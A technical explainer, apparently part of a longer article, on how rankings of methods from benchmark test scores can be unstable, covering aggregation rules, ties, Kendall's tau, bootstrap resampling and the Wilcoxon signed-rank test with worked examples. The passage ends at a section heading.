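# Rank instability in comparing methods: bootstrap resampling, average ranks and pairwise Wilcoxon tests on classifier benchmarks

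## How does a table of test scores become a ranking?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases with known answers, which researchers use to compare competing methods. In image classification, a test case is one picture with its correct label. In medical imaging, it may be one patient's scan with an expert's outline of a tumour. The comparison usually ends in a ranking, a list of the methods from best (rank 1) to worst, and the ranking can matter a good deal. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, surveyed 150 competitions in biomedical image analysis. They report that the field treats the winners as the state of the art and measures new work against them, and that some platforms pay a winner as much as a million euros.

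The test cases are only a sample, though, and a different sample of the same kind of pictures or patients might have produced a different ranking. Rank instability is the degree to which the ranking depends on the particular cases used. Researchers look for it with three tools, often in combination: they redraw the test set at random from its own cases (bootstrap resampling), average each method's ranks, and test the methods against each other in pairs, commonly with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. What these tools can show depends on the kind of score in the table and the rule that turns the scores into a ranking.

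### Scores for cases and scores for sets

A table of test scores has one row per test case and one column per method. Filling in every cell requires a per-case metric, a formula that turns a method's output on each case into a score. The simplest gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its mean over the test set is the accuracy. For outlines, the usual choice is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap.

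A set-level metric is defined only for a whole test set. The standard example is the area under the curve (AUC) of a classifier that scores each case for, say, disease. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) stresses that this makes it a statistic about pairs. A single case therefore has no AUC. The AUC of a test set also can't be computed by averaging the AUCs of its parts. Suppose one hospital contributes a positive case with score 0.9 and a negative one with 0.6, and another hospital contributes a positive case with 0.4 and a negative one with 0.1. The AUC within each hospital is 1. The pooled set has four positive-negative pairs, and the classifier ranks one of them wrongly (0.4 against 0.6), so the pooled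 AUC is 0.75.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "individual-level" and "sample-level" metrics. It classes accuracy as sample-level but notes that accuracy is just the mean of a right-or-wrong indicator. The indicator is what matters for ranking, because it gives each case its own score.

Some metrics come in both kinds under one name. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes how the F1 score, which measures how well a method finds objects, can be calculated for each image and then averaged, or calculated once from counts over the whole data set. The score is twice the number of objects found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. If a method finds all ten instruments in one image, but misses the only instrument in another and raises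 one false alarm there, the per-image scores are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The pooled counts give 20/22, or 0.91.

With a set-level metric, the table has only one row. For example, the detection task in the *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) used mean average precision, which combines the results from all test images into one value per team, so the organisers could only sort the teams by that value. Per-case metrics allow more ways to rank the teams.

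### Three routes from scores to places

The most common approach, aggregate-then-rank, averages each method's scores over the cases and then sorts the averages. Rank-then-aggregate ranks the methods within each case and then averages each method's ranks, and the method with the lowest mean rank comes first. In the survey by Maier-Hein and colleagues, 70% of the competition tasks that ranked entrants on a single metric used aggregate-then-rank, and 1% used rank-then-aggregate.

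Another way to rank methods is to count significant wins. The organisers of the instrument challenge ran a one-sided Wilcoxon test for each pair of teams, to check whether one team's scores exceeded the other's by more than chance would explain, and ordered the teams by their number of significant results. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (2025), a report on a contest in aligning medical scans, gives an example. On one measure, algorithm A significantly beats B and C, and B significantly beats C, so the wins are two, one and none and the order is A, B, C. On another measure, A again beats both, but neither B nor C significantly beats the other, so A is first and B and C tie for last. This kind of ranking can mislead because a method may collect its wins against weak rivals. The instrument challenge report warns that a team ranked above another need not have performed significantly better than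 it.

The routes can produce different rankings, even on a small table. The table below shows Dice scores for three methods on five cases, with each method's rank within the case in brackets.

| Case | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 (2) | 0.86 (1) | 0.70 (3) |
| 2 | 0.88 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 0.75 (3) |
| 3 | 0.79 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.72 (3) |
| 4 | 0.91 (2) | 0.92 (1) | 0.80 (3) |
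| 5 | 0.85 (1) | 0.25 (3) | 0.78 (2) |
| Mean score | 0.854 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Mean rank | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Aggregate-then-rank gives A, C, B, while rank-then-aggregate gives B, A, C. B moves from last to first because the mean score includes the size of each gap, whereas ranks keep only the order within each case. B beats A four times, by 0.06 in total, and loses to it once, by 0.60. If B had scored 0.77 on case 5, its mean score would have risen to 0.850, but its mean rank would still be 1.4.

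Other rules give different rankings. Ranking by median score, which a single bad case hardly moves, puts B first (0.86 against 0.85 for A). In one-sided Wilcoxon tests at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant win is A over C, so counting wins puts A first and ties B with C. *Manekko* (2026), a paper on models for three-dimensional medical scans, instead ranks each method by how many competitors are significantly better than it. On this table, that rule ties A with B for first place and puts C last.

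Ranks do not reflect the size of the gap between two scores. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) calls this "magnitude-blindness" and regards it as a defect. In one of its artificial examples, a method scores 0.81 against a rival's 0.80 on thirty data sets and 0.10 against 0.95 on ten more. With a weak third method in the comparison, the first method has the better mean rank, 1.25 against the rival's 1.75, although its mean score is 0.63 and the rival's is 0.84. It is hard to think of a user who would prefer the first method.

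But *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) argues for ranks when each row of the table is a whole data set. Error rates on unrelated problems may not be comparable, in which case their average has no clear meaning. An average also lets one total failure outweigh fair results everywhere else. Comparability is much less of a concern when all the rows are cases from one test set, scored by one metric, but outliers are still a problem. Whether to discount B's failure on case 5 as an accident or treat it as the most important result in the table can't be settled by any ranking rule, because it depends on what the method is for.

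A method's mean rank, unlike its mean score, also depends on which other methods are in the table, because its rank in each case is one plus the number of methods that beat it there. If we add three more methods that behave like C, below both A and B on cases 1 to 4 and between them on case 5, B drops to sixth place on case 5 and its mean rank becomes 2.0. A stays at 1.8 and now leads, though no score of A or B has changed. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) found the same dependence with seven real classifiers on 54 data sets. Whether a test on mean ranks found a difference between two of them could depend on which others were in the comparison.

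### Ties

Two methods often get the same score on a case. Comparisons of classifiers usually give each of them the average of the places they share, so two methods that tie for first both get 1.5 and the next one gets 3. Demšar follows this rule, and *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) includes it in its outline of the standard procedure. Competition organisers often prefer to give tied entrants the best of the shared places, so that two entrants who tie for first both count as winners.

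With right-or-wrong scores almost every case has ties, so the choice of rule for ranking them matters. Suppose that c out of k methods classify a case correctly. The average rule gives each correct method rank (c + 1)/2 and each wrong one (c + k + 1)/2, so an error adds k/2 to a method's rank whatever c is. A method's mean rank is then a constant minus k/2 times its accuracy, and ranking by accuracy gives the same order as ranking by mean rank over cases. The best-place rule gives the correct methods rank 1 and the wrong ones c + 1. An error then adds c, which is larger on a case that most rivals got right, so two methods of equal accuracy can have different mean ranks.

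### Ranks over cases, bootstrap samples and data sets

The ranks so far came from single test cases. The *LNQ 2023 challenge* (2024), a contest in outlining lymph nodes in the chest, used the term "rank-then-aggregate" in this sense, but elsewhere the term refers to rather different calculations.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, rank 13 ways of scoring confidence for classifiers that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. Their two metrics, AURC and AUGRC, are areas under curves that plot the risk of an error against the share of cases the classifier accepts. They drew 500 bootstrap samples, which are test sets of the original size drawn with replacement from the real one, ranked the methods on each, and averaged each method's 500 ranks. They could not rank the methods case by case because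 both metrics depend on how confidence orders multiple cases.

Demšar treats each data set as one observation. Each method gets one score per data set, and comparing those scores gives the ranks. The sample size is the number of data sets, usually well below 30. But *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) finds no consensus on how to form an overall ranking from several data sets.

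A mean rank over cases describes how a method tends to place on an individual case, and a mean rank over data sets describes how it tends to place on a whole problem of the kind the benchmark collects. A mean rank over bootstrap samples estimates where the method would place, on average, if someone drew the test set again and repeated the entire ranking. Averaging ranks over cases and averaging them over bootstrap samples are both called rank-then-aggregate, but they can produce different winners from the same scores. In the table above, B has the better mean rank over the five cases, 1.4 against 1.8 for A. If we instead draw bootstrap samples of five cases and rank the methods by mean score in each, B places ahead of A only when case 5 is missing from the sample, which happens with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 0.33. Over all possible samples, A's mean rank is 1.33 and B's is 2.18.

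The choice of unit also determines how much each data set counts. *Manekko* pools the cases from 15 data sets into one list before averaging, so every case counts equally. Its evaluation sets range from 10 to 675 scans, which gives the largest data set more than sixty times the influence of the smallest. Ranking by data set would have given them the same weight.

### Stability under new cases and agreement between rules

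Ranking stability is how little a ranking changes when the test cases are drawn again and the ranking rule stays the same. Sensitivity to the rule is how much the ranking changes when a different rule is applied to the same cases. *Manekko* examines the two separately, by comparing five rules on the same scores and by applying one rule to 1,000 bootstrap samples. Its leading model came first under all five rules, but that alone does not show whether it would also lead on new cases.

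Two ranking rules can agree on a winner that is unstable under resampling, or disagree when each rule's winner is stable. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 21 of 100 pictures, with one right on 11 of them and the other on 10. Accuracy and mean rank must produce the same winner, for the reason given under ties, but a new set of pictures could easily reverse the order. Now suppose the five-case table is repeated a hundred times, with 500 different patients in the same pattern. New samples would hardly ever move A from first place by mean score, or B from first place by mean rank, so both winners are stable even though they differ. Maier-Hein and colleagues found, in competition data, that rankings were more stable under resampling when aggregation came before ranking, but greater stability does not by itself make a rule a better guide to what a user needs.

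To put a number on either kind of change, researchers commonly use Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings of the same methods. Take every pair of methods. The pair is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they do not. With k methods there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose the full test set ranks four methods A, B, C, D, and a bootstrap sample ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs, A–B and C–D have changed order and the other four have not, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. *LNQ 2023 challenge* uses tau to compare the official ranking with the one from each bootstrap sample. Tau works equally well for comparing the rankings that two rules produce from the same scores. The rankings A, C, B and B, A,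 C from the table agree on one pair out of three, so their tau is −0.33.

Tau gives every pair of methods the same weight, regardless of their position in the ranking. With four methods ranked A to D, swapping only A and B gives a tau of 0.67, and so does swapping only C and D, but just the first swap changes the winner. Maier-Hein and colleagues caution that critical changes in ranking can occur even at a tau of 0.85.

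## What does resampling the test set show about a ranking?

The direct way to check whether a ranking would hold on new test cases is to collect new cases and rank the methods again. Researchers can seldom do this, so they use the bootstrap, which draws cases at random from the existing test set. If those cases resemble the population they came from, this approximates drawing from the population. The approximation works well for a method's score but less well for its rank.

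### Drawing test sets from the test set

*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2019) describes the resampling procedure for medical imaging competitions. The procedure starts from a table with n test cases as rows and the methods as columns.

1. Draw n cases at random from the table, with replacement, so that a case can turn up twice or not at all.
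2. Take the whole row for each drawn case, so that every method faces the same cases.
3. Recompute each method's score on the drawn cases and rank the methods by the same rule as before.
4. Record the ranking, and repeat the steps many times, commonly 1,000.

A bootstrap sample typically contains about 63% of the original cases, some of them more than once. Each sample is a complete test set, so the procedure works for set-level metrics such as the AUC as well as for per-case metrics. With 1,000 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. More repetitions reduce this simulation error but can't make up for a shortage of test cases. The methods' outputs also stay fixed, so the results don't include variation from retraining.

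Resampling assumes that the cases drawn are independent. If a test set holds ten images from each patient, the patients are the independent units, so the draw should pick patients and take all their images. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) does the same with language models run several times on each prompt, drawing prompts and keeping all the runs on each one.

Step 2 makes the draw paired, and it matters a good deal. Some cases are hard for nearly every method, so a sample with many hard cases lowers all the scores together and leaves the gaps between them largely intact. Pernot and Savin (2020), in *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*, explain this with the formula for the variance of a difference between two scores:

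var(s₁ − s₂) = var(s₁) + var(s₂) − 2 cov(s₁, s₂).

The covariance is usually positive when two methods are tested on the same cases, which makes the variance of the gap smaller than the sum of the two separate variances. Drawing a separate sample for each method sets the covariance to zero. Suppose one classifier labels 160 of 200 pictures correctly and another labels 154 correctly. They disagree on only ten pictures, and the first gets eight of those right and the second gets two. With paired draws, the second classifier scores higher in about 2% of bootstrap samples, counting each tie as half. With separate draws, it scores higher in about 23%.

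Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, recommend drawing a separate resample for each gene when ranking thousands of genes measured on a small number of people. They want probabilities that are conditional on the resample for one gene. With a shared draw, that resample fixes the resamples for all the other genes, so the conditional probabilities become zeros and ones. Comparing two classifiers on the same pictures doesn't need this conditioning, so their argument doesn't count against pairing there.

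### Summaries of a thousand rankings

The fullest summary is a table of how often each method takes each rank. The five-case table of Dice scores in the previous section is small enough to work out exactly, without simulation. By mean score, the order there was A, C, B. Over all possible bootstrap samples, with tied places split evenly, the three methods take the ranks with these frequencies:

| Method | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
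|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 51% | 49% |
| B | 33% | 16% | 51% |

B ranks either first or last in most samples, which its mean rank of 2.18 doesn't show. C never ranks first because A beats it on all five cases, and therefore in every resample.

Pernot and Savin call such a table a ranking probability matrix. Wiesenfarth and colleagues draw it as a blob plot, with the methods along one axis and the ranks along the other. Each blob's area is proportional to how often the method took that rank. A cross marks the method's median rank, and a line shows the 95% percentile interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its ranks. In the example, the intervals are 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B and 2 to 3 for C. A few large blobs along the diagonal indicate a stable ranking, and many blobs of similar size indicate an unstable one.

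To describe the ranking as a whole, researchers compute Kendall's tau between the full-data ranking and the ranking from each bootstrap sample. challengeR, the software package Wiesenfarth and colleagues released with their paper, shows these values as a violin plot, which is a box plot inside an outline that is wider where values are more common. In the example, tau is 1 in 51% of samples, 0.33 in 16% and −0.33 in 33%, with a mean of 0.45.

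Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, instead average tau over pairs of resampled rankings. This gives a lower value on the same data (0.37 in the example) because both rankings in each comparison now vary by chance. Readers therefore need to know which comparison a mean tau describes.

A simpler summary is how often the top method stays first, or how often each method keeps its rank. In Sarkar's comparison of eight language models, the last model kept its rank in 99% of samples, the first in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself, because a method in the middle can move up or down, while a method at either end can move in only one direction.

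For two particular methods, the natural summary is the bootstrap share, the fraction of bootstrap samples in which one scores better than the other. Its label should make clear which method is counted as better. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), a report on a contest in detecting errors made by vision-language models, gives a mean rank, a 95% rank interval and such a share for each system, from 25,000 samples. It describes the share as the probability that a system outranks the next one down. But it treats a value of 0.35 as closer to significance than values near 0.47, which makes sense only if the share is the probability that the next system ranks higher.

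The size of the draw affects every one of these summaries. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tests language models on 899 items and reports how stable the ranking of the top ten is when the draw contains 50%, 70% or 90% of them. Mean tau rises from 0.89 to 0.93 and 0.97, and the leader stays first in 94%, 98% and 100% of draws. If no item appears twice in a draw, as is usual in subsampling, scores from the 90% draws vary around the full score only a third as much as scores from an ordinary bootstrap, because each draw is nearly the whole test. The 90% figures are therefore weak evidence of how the ranking would hold up on new items. Scores from draws of half the items vary about as much as those from the ordinary bootstrap, so 0.89 and 94% are the figures to compare with other studies.

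### A clear order and a random one

Wiesenfarth and colleagues built two artificial competitions to demonstrate these displays. Each has five algorithms and 50 test cases, with scores between 0 and 1 that imitate Dice coefficients. In the first, which is the ideal case for organisers, the best algorithm's scores are drawn at random from between 0.9 and 1, the second's from between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on down to between 0.5 and 0.6 for the fifth. In the second competition, all 250 scores come from one distribution, so no algorithm is better than any other. Chance alone would still separate the best and worst means by roughly 0.05.

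Both competitions rank the algorithms in the same order, from A₁ to A₅, so a reader who saw only the rankings could not tell the competitions apart, even though all five algorithms in the random competition deserve the same rank.

Bootstrapping the test set clearly distinguishes the ideal competition from the random one. In the ideal competition, A₁ beats A₂ on every case, A₂ beats A₃ on every case, and so on, so every bootstrap sample reproduces the order and tau is always 1. In the random competition, the algorithms' ranks vary widely across bootstrap samples, as do the values of tau. Rankings between these extremes are harder to interpret, because a ranking produced by chance can also look moderately stable.

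### Why the observed order looks too secure

Suppose two methods have the same true score, so only luck separates them on any test set. Each would win on half of fresh test sets, but the share of bootstrap resamples that each wins is usually not near 50%. The calculation that follows is the author's own.

Let D be the gap between the two methods on the observed test set, and let s be its standard error. If the test set is reasonably large, D is approximately normal with mean 0. The gaps in the bootstrap samples are approximately normal too, with the same standard error, but their mean is D. The first method's bootstrap share is therefore

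share = Φ(D/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Since D/s is itself a standard normal variable, Φ(D/s) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A share of 3% is as likely as one of 50% or 97%.

When two methods are equally good, the observed winner is the one that wins more than half of the bootstrap samples, so its share of wins is uniform between 50% and 100% and averages 75%. It would win only 50% of fresh test sets. In one out of five such comparisons, it wins at least 90% of the bootstrap samples, and in one out of ten it wins at least 95%.

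The excess arises because the bootstrap treats the observed gap as the true one. Any luck that helped a method in the original test set carries over into every sample drawn from it. The problem remains even when the methods truly differ. For example, a bootstrap share of 95% corresponds to an observed gap of 1.64 standard errors. If all true gaps were equally plausible beforehand, a fresh test set of the same size would preserve the order with probability Φ(1.64/√2), or about 88%.

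A bootstrap share is thus closer to a p-value than to a forecast. Pernot and Savin note that their inversion probability, the fraction of bootstrap samples in which the observed order reverses, is about half the two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the two scores are equal. An inversion probability of 2.5% therefore corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. If the bootstrap share is read this way, its uniform distribution is expected, because a p-value is uniformly distributed when there is no difference.

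### Ranks near a tie

The usual theory of the bootstrap covers statistics that change smoothly, such as a mean score, where a small change in the data makes a small change in the result. A rank instead jumps by a whole place when the gap between two methods crosses zero. This jump matters only when the gap is close to zero, where a new test set or a bootstrap sample can reverse their order.

Hall and Miller write the true gap between two methods as ω/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so that ω measures the gap on the scale of the sampling noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the methods on a single case, their main theorem implies that the better method wins on a fresh test set with probability Φ(ω/σ). The bootstrap instead estimates this probability as Φ(ω/σ + Z), where Z is a standard normal variable whose value the original test set determines.

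When ω is large, both probabilities are close to 1 and Z hardly matters. When ω is zero or small, Z dominates, and its effect does not shrink as n grows, because a larger test set reduces the chance error in the observed gap and the spread of the bootstrap samples at the same rate. Hall and Miller conclude that the standard bootstrap generally gives the right distribution for a rank only if the method is certain to get one particular rank. But they find that the bootstrap often correctly identifies which ranks are possible, even when it gets their probabilities wrong.

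Exact ties between real methods must be rare, but near ties are not. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of 1,000 pictures, the standard error of their gap in accuracy is about one percentage point, so a true difference of half a point behaves much like a tie. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, concludes from earlier theoretical work that rank intervals from the simple bootstrap are too narrow when scores are tied or nearly tied.

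Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, measured how much too narrow bootstrap rank intervals are. They simulated 10 or 30 models with known true scores and gave each model 10 or 200 noisy results. To create ties, they replaced some of the true scores with their common mean. They built rank intervals at nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%, and repeated each setting 500 times. One set of intervals used the percentiles of bootstrap ranks, and the other used pairwise significance tests, which a later section explains. A tied model's interval had to contain every rank in the tie, so if three models tied for places 2 to 4, each of their intervals had to include 2, 3 and 4.

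With ties, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the intervals from tests. Without ties, coverage was 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for the tests. At the 95% level, with 30 uncorrelated models, increasing the number of results per model from ten to two hundred barely changed bootstrap coverage, which was 57% with ten and 57% to 58% with two hundred. With 10 models, it rose from 71% to about 77%, still far below 95%.

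Where there were no ties, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks as often as intended and were much shorter than the others, in one setting spanning 14% of the possible range of ranks against 25%. The coverage test is also severe for a percentile interval, which describes where a method's *observed* rank would fall on another test set and which Hall and Miller therefore call a prediction interval. Suppose 50 methods are exactly equal and each takes every rank with probability 2%. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so even an interval from the correct distribution would exclude first and last place. This may explain some of the shortfall among 30 models, but it can't explain the failures among 10, where an equal method should take each rank 10% of the time.

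### Drawing fewer cases

One remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m cases instead of n, with m smaller than n. Smaller samples vary more, so the gaps between methods vary more across resamples, while the part of the observed gap that is due to chance stays the same size. If m grows with the test set but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it, the chance part becomes negligible compared with the variation across resamples, and two equal methods each approach a share of 50%. Hall and Miller proved that this restores the correct distribution of ranks when the methods' true scores are fixed, even if some are tied. It may still fail if the true gaps are about as large as the sampling noise.

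In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) apply the remedy to leaderboards of language models. They assume that the set of models is fixed, the tasks are drawn independently from one population, and the scores are bounded. Different models' results on the same task may depend on each other in any way, because resampling keeps each task's results together. The proof also requires the models to fall into groups whose members have exactly equal true scores, with a definite gap between groups. They call this an idealisation of groups of models too close to separate. Under these assumptions, the bootstrap rank frequencies converge to those that fresh test sets of the original size would give.

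The theory does not fix m for a test set of a given size. Xu and colleagues use m = n^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With that m, each of the two tied leaders ranks first in only about 30% of samples. Hall and Miller derive a much smaller optimal m, which is proportional to √n when there are few methods. For n = 500, √n is about 22, but the constant of proportionality is hard to estimate from data.

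How much the choice matters follows from the author's calculation above. Drawing m cases changes the share of one of two equal methods to Φ(√(m/n) · D/s), and the observed winner's average share becomes

1/2 + arctan(√(m/n))/π.

This is 75% for m = n, as before, 70% for 268 cases out of 500, and 57% for 22 out of 500. The rule m = n^0.9, which gives the 268 cases, therefore removes only about a fifth of the excess at this size. The ratio m/n also falls slowly as the test set grows, to 40% for 10,000 cases and 25% for a million.

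A small m can make a settled order look doubtful, as Xu and colleagues show with two simulated models on 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 60%, a gap of more than three standard errors, the better model would almost never lose on a fresh test set. It came first in 96.9% of resamples with m = n^0.9, but in only 80.8% with m = n^0.6, or 41 tasks. When the rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won on 43.4% of fresh test sets. With the larger m, the better model came first in 54.1% of resamples on average, which correctly leaves the order uncertain.

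In their simulations, an exponent of 0.9 was a good compromise. Exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 did about equally well when the models were close together, larger ones did best when the models were far apart, and smaller ones did best when all the models were tied. But the simulations compared exponents by the error in scores, after a correction for the luck of the top-ranked models. They did not measure which exponent gives the most accurate rank frequencies, and the arithmetic for equal methods suggests a smaller one for that purpose. Since nobody knows beforehand how close the methods are, it seems wise to report the frequencies for two or three values of m. Pernot and Savin keep the standard bootstrap for simplicity, and regard its results as a reasonable qualitative picture of the uncertainty.

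Another approach is to bootstrap the score differences, which change smoothly, unlike ranks, and then work out the possible ranks. *csranks* (2024), which describes a software package for inference on ranks, follows a construction by Mogstad and colleagues that starts with simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between one method and all the others. The best rank a method could have is then one plus the number of methods clearly ahead of it. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) applies the same idea to ranking political parties, and confirms that valid intervals for the differences produce valid sets of ranks.

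### Very small test sets

Every form of the bootstrap draws only on the cases in the test set. If a method fails badly on 2% of patients, a test set of 50 patients has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no such failure, and then no bootstrap sample will contain one either. A small test set can also overrepresent a rare failure. In the five-case example, B's single failure makes up a fifth of the data, but five cases are too few to tell whether the true rate is one in five or one in fifty.

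Small test sets also produce false certainty. If one method beats another on all five cases in a test set, its bootstrap share is 100%, however many samples are drawn. But if two methods are equally likely to win each case, one of them will win all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With three cases, the probability is 25%. The top model in Sarkar's table had usable results on three prompts, while most of the others had about twenty. When 22 prompts are drawn with replacement from the study's 22, about 4% of draws will contain none of those three, leaving the top model without a score.

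The minimum number of test cases for a paired bootstrap comparison depends on the metric. Pernot and Savin cite simulations in which comparisons of quantiles, up to the 90th percentile, needed at least 30 cases to keep false positives near the intended 5%. They apply the same minimum to mean absolute errors. For the 95th percentile of the errors, which depends on a handful of the worst cases, they found in their own simulations that at least 60 were needed.

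These minimums are for reliably testing one method against another, and a test set that meets them may still be far too small to rank a long list of methods. *PubTables-v2* (2025), which introduces a collection of documents for testing table extraction, drew 1,000 small test sets from 7,680 pages. With 63 pages per test set, about 90% of all pairs of models kept the order they had on the full set. The figure was 67% for models next to each other in the ranking, and fewer than 1% of the small test sets reproduced the whole ranking.

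## What does a one-sided pairwise Wilcoxon test establish?

The bootstrap describes how a whole ranking varies. To compare two methods, researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It uses the difference between the two methods' scores on each test case, so it needs a metric that can be computed for each case. Its p-value is the probability of a lead at least as strong as the observed one if neither method were better.

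### The test worked by hand

Suppose that methods A and B outline a tumour on the same eight scans. A's Dice score minus B's, in percentage points, is +5, +4, +3, +2, +1.5, +1, −0.5 and −6. The first step is to rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs:

| Difference | −0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

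The ranks of A's wins add up to 27 and those of its losses to 9. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The eight differences would then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs, and in 32 of them the negative ranks add up to 9 or less. The one-sided p-value for A being better is therefore 32/256, or 0.125, well above the usual 5% threshold.

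The Wilcoxon test uses the size of a difference only to rank it. The sign test ignores size and counts wins, so A's six wins out of eight give p = 37/256, or 0.145. The permutation test flips the signs in the same 256 ways as the Wilcoxon test but adds up the differences themselves instead of their ranks. This gives p = 45/256, or 0.176, because the 6-point loss then counts for more.

*UI-VISA* (2026) compares a new method for outlining blood vessels with U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on 26 images. The new method won on 17 images by Dice (one-sided p = 0.104) and on 18 by clDice, a metric of how well an outline preserves the connected structure of the vessels (p = 0.023). The extra win explains only part of the difference in p-values, since a sign test would give 0.084 and 0.038. The rest comes from the ranks, because the new method's losses were relatively large on Dice and relatively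 small on clDice.

A one-sided p-value applies to only one direction of difference. In the example with eight scans, the p-value for B being better is 231/256, or 0.90. A two-sided test covers both directions and doubles the smaller one-sided p-value, which gives 0.25. A one-sided test is easier to pass, but its 5% error rate holds only if researchers choose the direction before they see the scores. If they test whichever method happens to lead, equal methods produce a false positive about 10% of the time. Researchers ranking methods usually have no reason to choose a direction beforehand, so they test both directions for every pair and correct for the number of tests.

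### What the null hypothesis assumes

The null hypothesis is that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero, so that a 3-point win for A is as likely as a 3-point loss. The one-sided alternative is that the differences tend to favour A. A small p-value means that the observed ranks would be unusual under the null hypothesis. As Demšar points out, the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

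Independence fails when several rows of the table come from one patient. *Camyla* (2026), which presents a system for automated research on medical image segmentation, tests 40 of its winning experiments against a baseline. For three-dimensional scans, it treats every slice that contains the target structure as a separate pair, which gives hundreds to thousands of pairs per data set. It reports a significant improvement on at least one metric in 70% of these experiments.

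The same method tends to win on neighbouring slices of one scan, so these slices add much less evidence than the same number of independent slices would. In an extreme case, a method might win on all 50 slices from each of seven patients and lose on all 50 from each of three others. A sign test on the ten patients gives p = 0.17, whereas a sign test on the 500 slices gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. Real slices agree less completely, but the slice-level p-value is still too small. Running the test on bootstrap samples, which a later section examines, also breaks the independence assumption.

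Even with independent cases, the test concerns the pseudomedian of the differences, not a comparison of means. To find the pseudomedian, average every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and take the median of those averages. The eight differences in the example give 36 averages, of which 27 are positive and 9 are negative. These counts equal the two rank sums, as they always do when there are no zeros or ties, so the test in effect checks whether clearly more than half of the averages are positive.

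The pseudomedian in the example is 1.75 points and the mean is 1.25. If A had lost the last scan by 60 points instead of 6, the mean would have dropped to −5.5, but the ranks, the p-value and the pseudomedian would not have changed. A significant result therefore supports the claim that A typically scores higher than B on a case, but not necessarily that A has a higher average score. The two claims are equivalent if the differences are symmetric, because the mean and the pseudomedian are then equal.

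### Zeros, ties and right-or-wrong scores

When two methods get the same score on a case, their difference is zero and has no sign. Wilcoxon's original rule drops such cases, and Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, notes that this is still the default in software. Demšar splits their ranks evenly between the positive and negative rank sums, because ties support the null hypothesis. In his example, which compares two versions of a decision-tree learner on 14 data sets with two ties, the choice hardly matters. Splitting gives rank sums of 93 and 12, dropping gives 71.5 and 6.5, and both results are about 2.5 standard deviations from the value expected under the null hypothesis.

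The choice matters much more when zeros are common. Suppose two methods tie on 90 of 100 cases and A wins nine of the other ten, all by the same amount. Dropping the zeros gives an exact p-value of 11/1024, or 0.011. Splitting their ranks gives about 0.09 by the usual large-sample formula. Dropping the zeros is better here because that formula assumes all 100 differences have random signs, and 90 of them have no sign.

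Nonzero differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. With right-or-wrong scores, this turns the signed-rank test into a sign test. Every difference is +1, 0 or −1, so once the zeros are dropped, all the remaining differences have the same rank. Each rank sum is then one method's number of wins multiplied by that rank.

The previous section described two classifiers that disagree on ten pictures, of which the first gets eight right and the second two. The exact one-sided p-value is 56/1024, or 0.055, which is above the 5% threshold. Software often switches to a normal approximation when there are ties, which gives about 0.03, below the threshold. An exact sign test on the disagreements, also called the exact McNemar test, avoids this problem.

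The one advantage of right-or-wrong scores is that the test does compare means. The differences are +1, 0 or −1, and their distribution is symmetric about zero exactly when the two classifiers are equally accurate.

### Skewed differences and false positives

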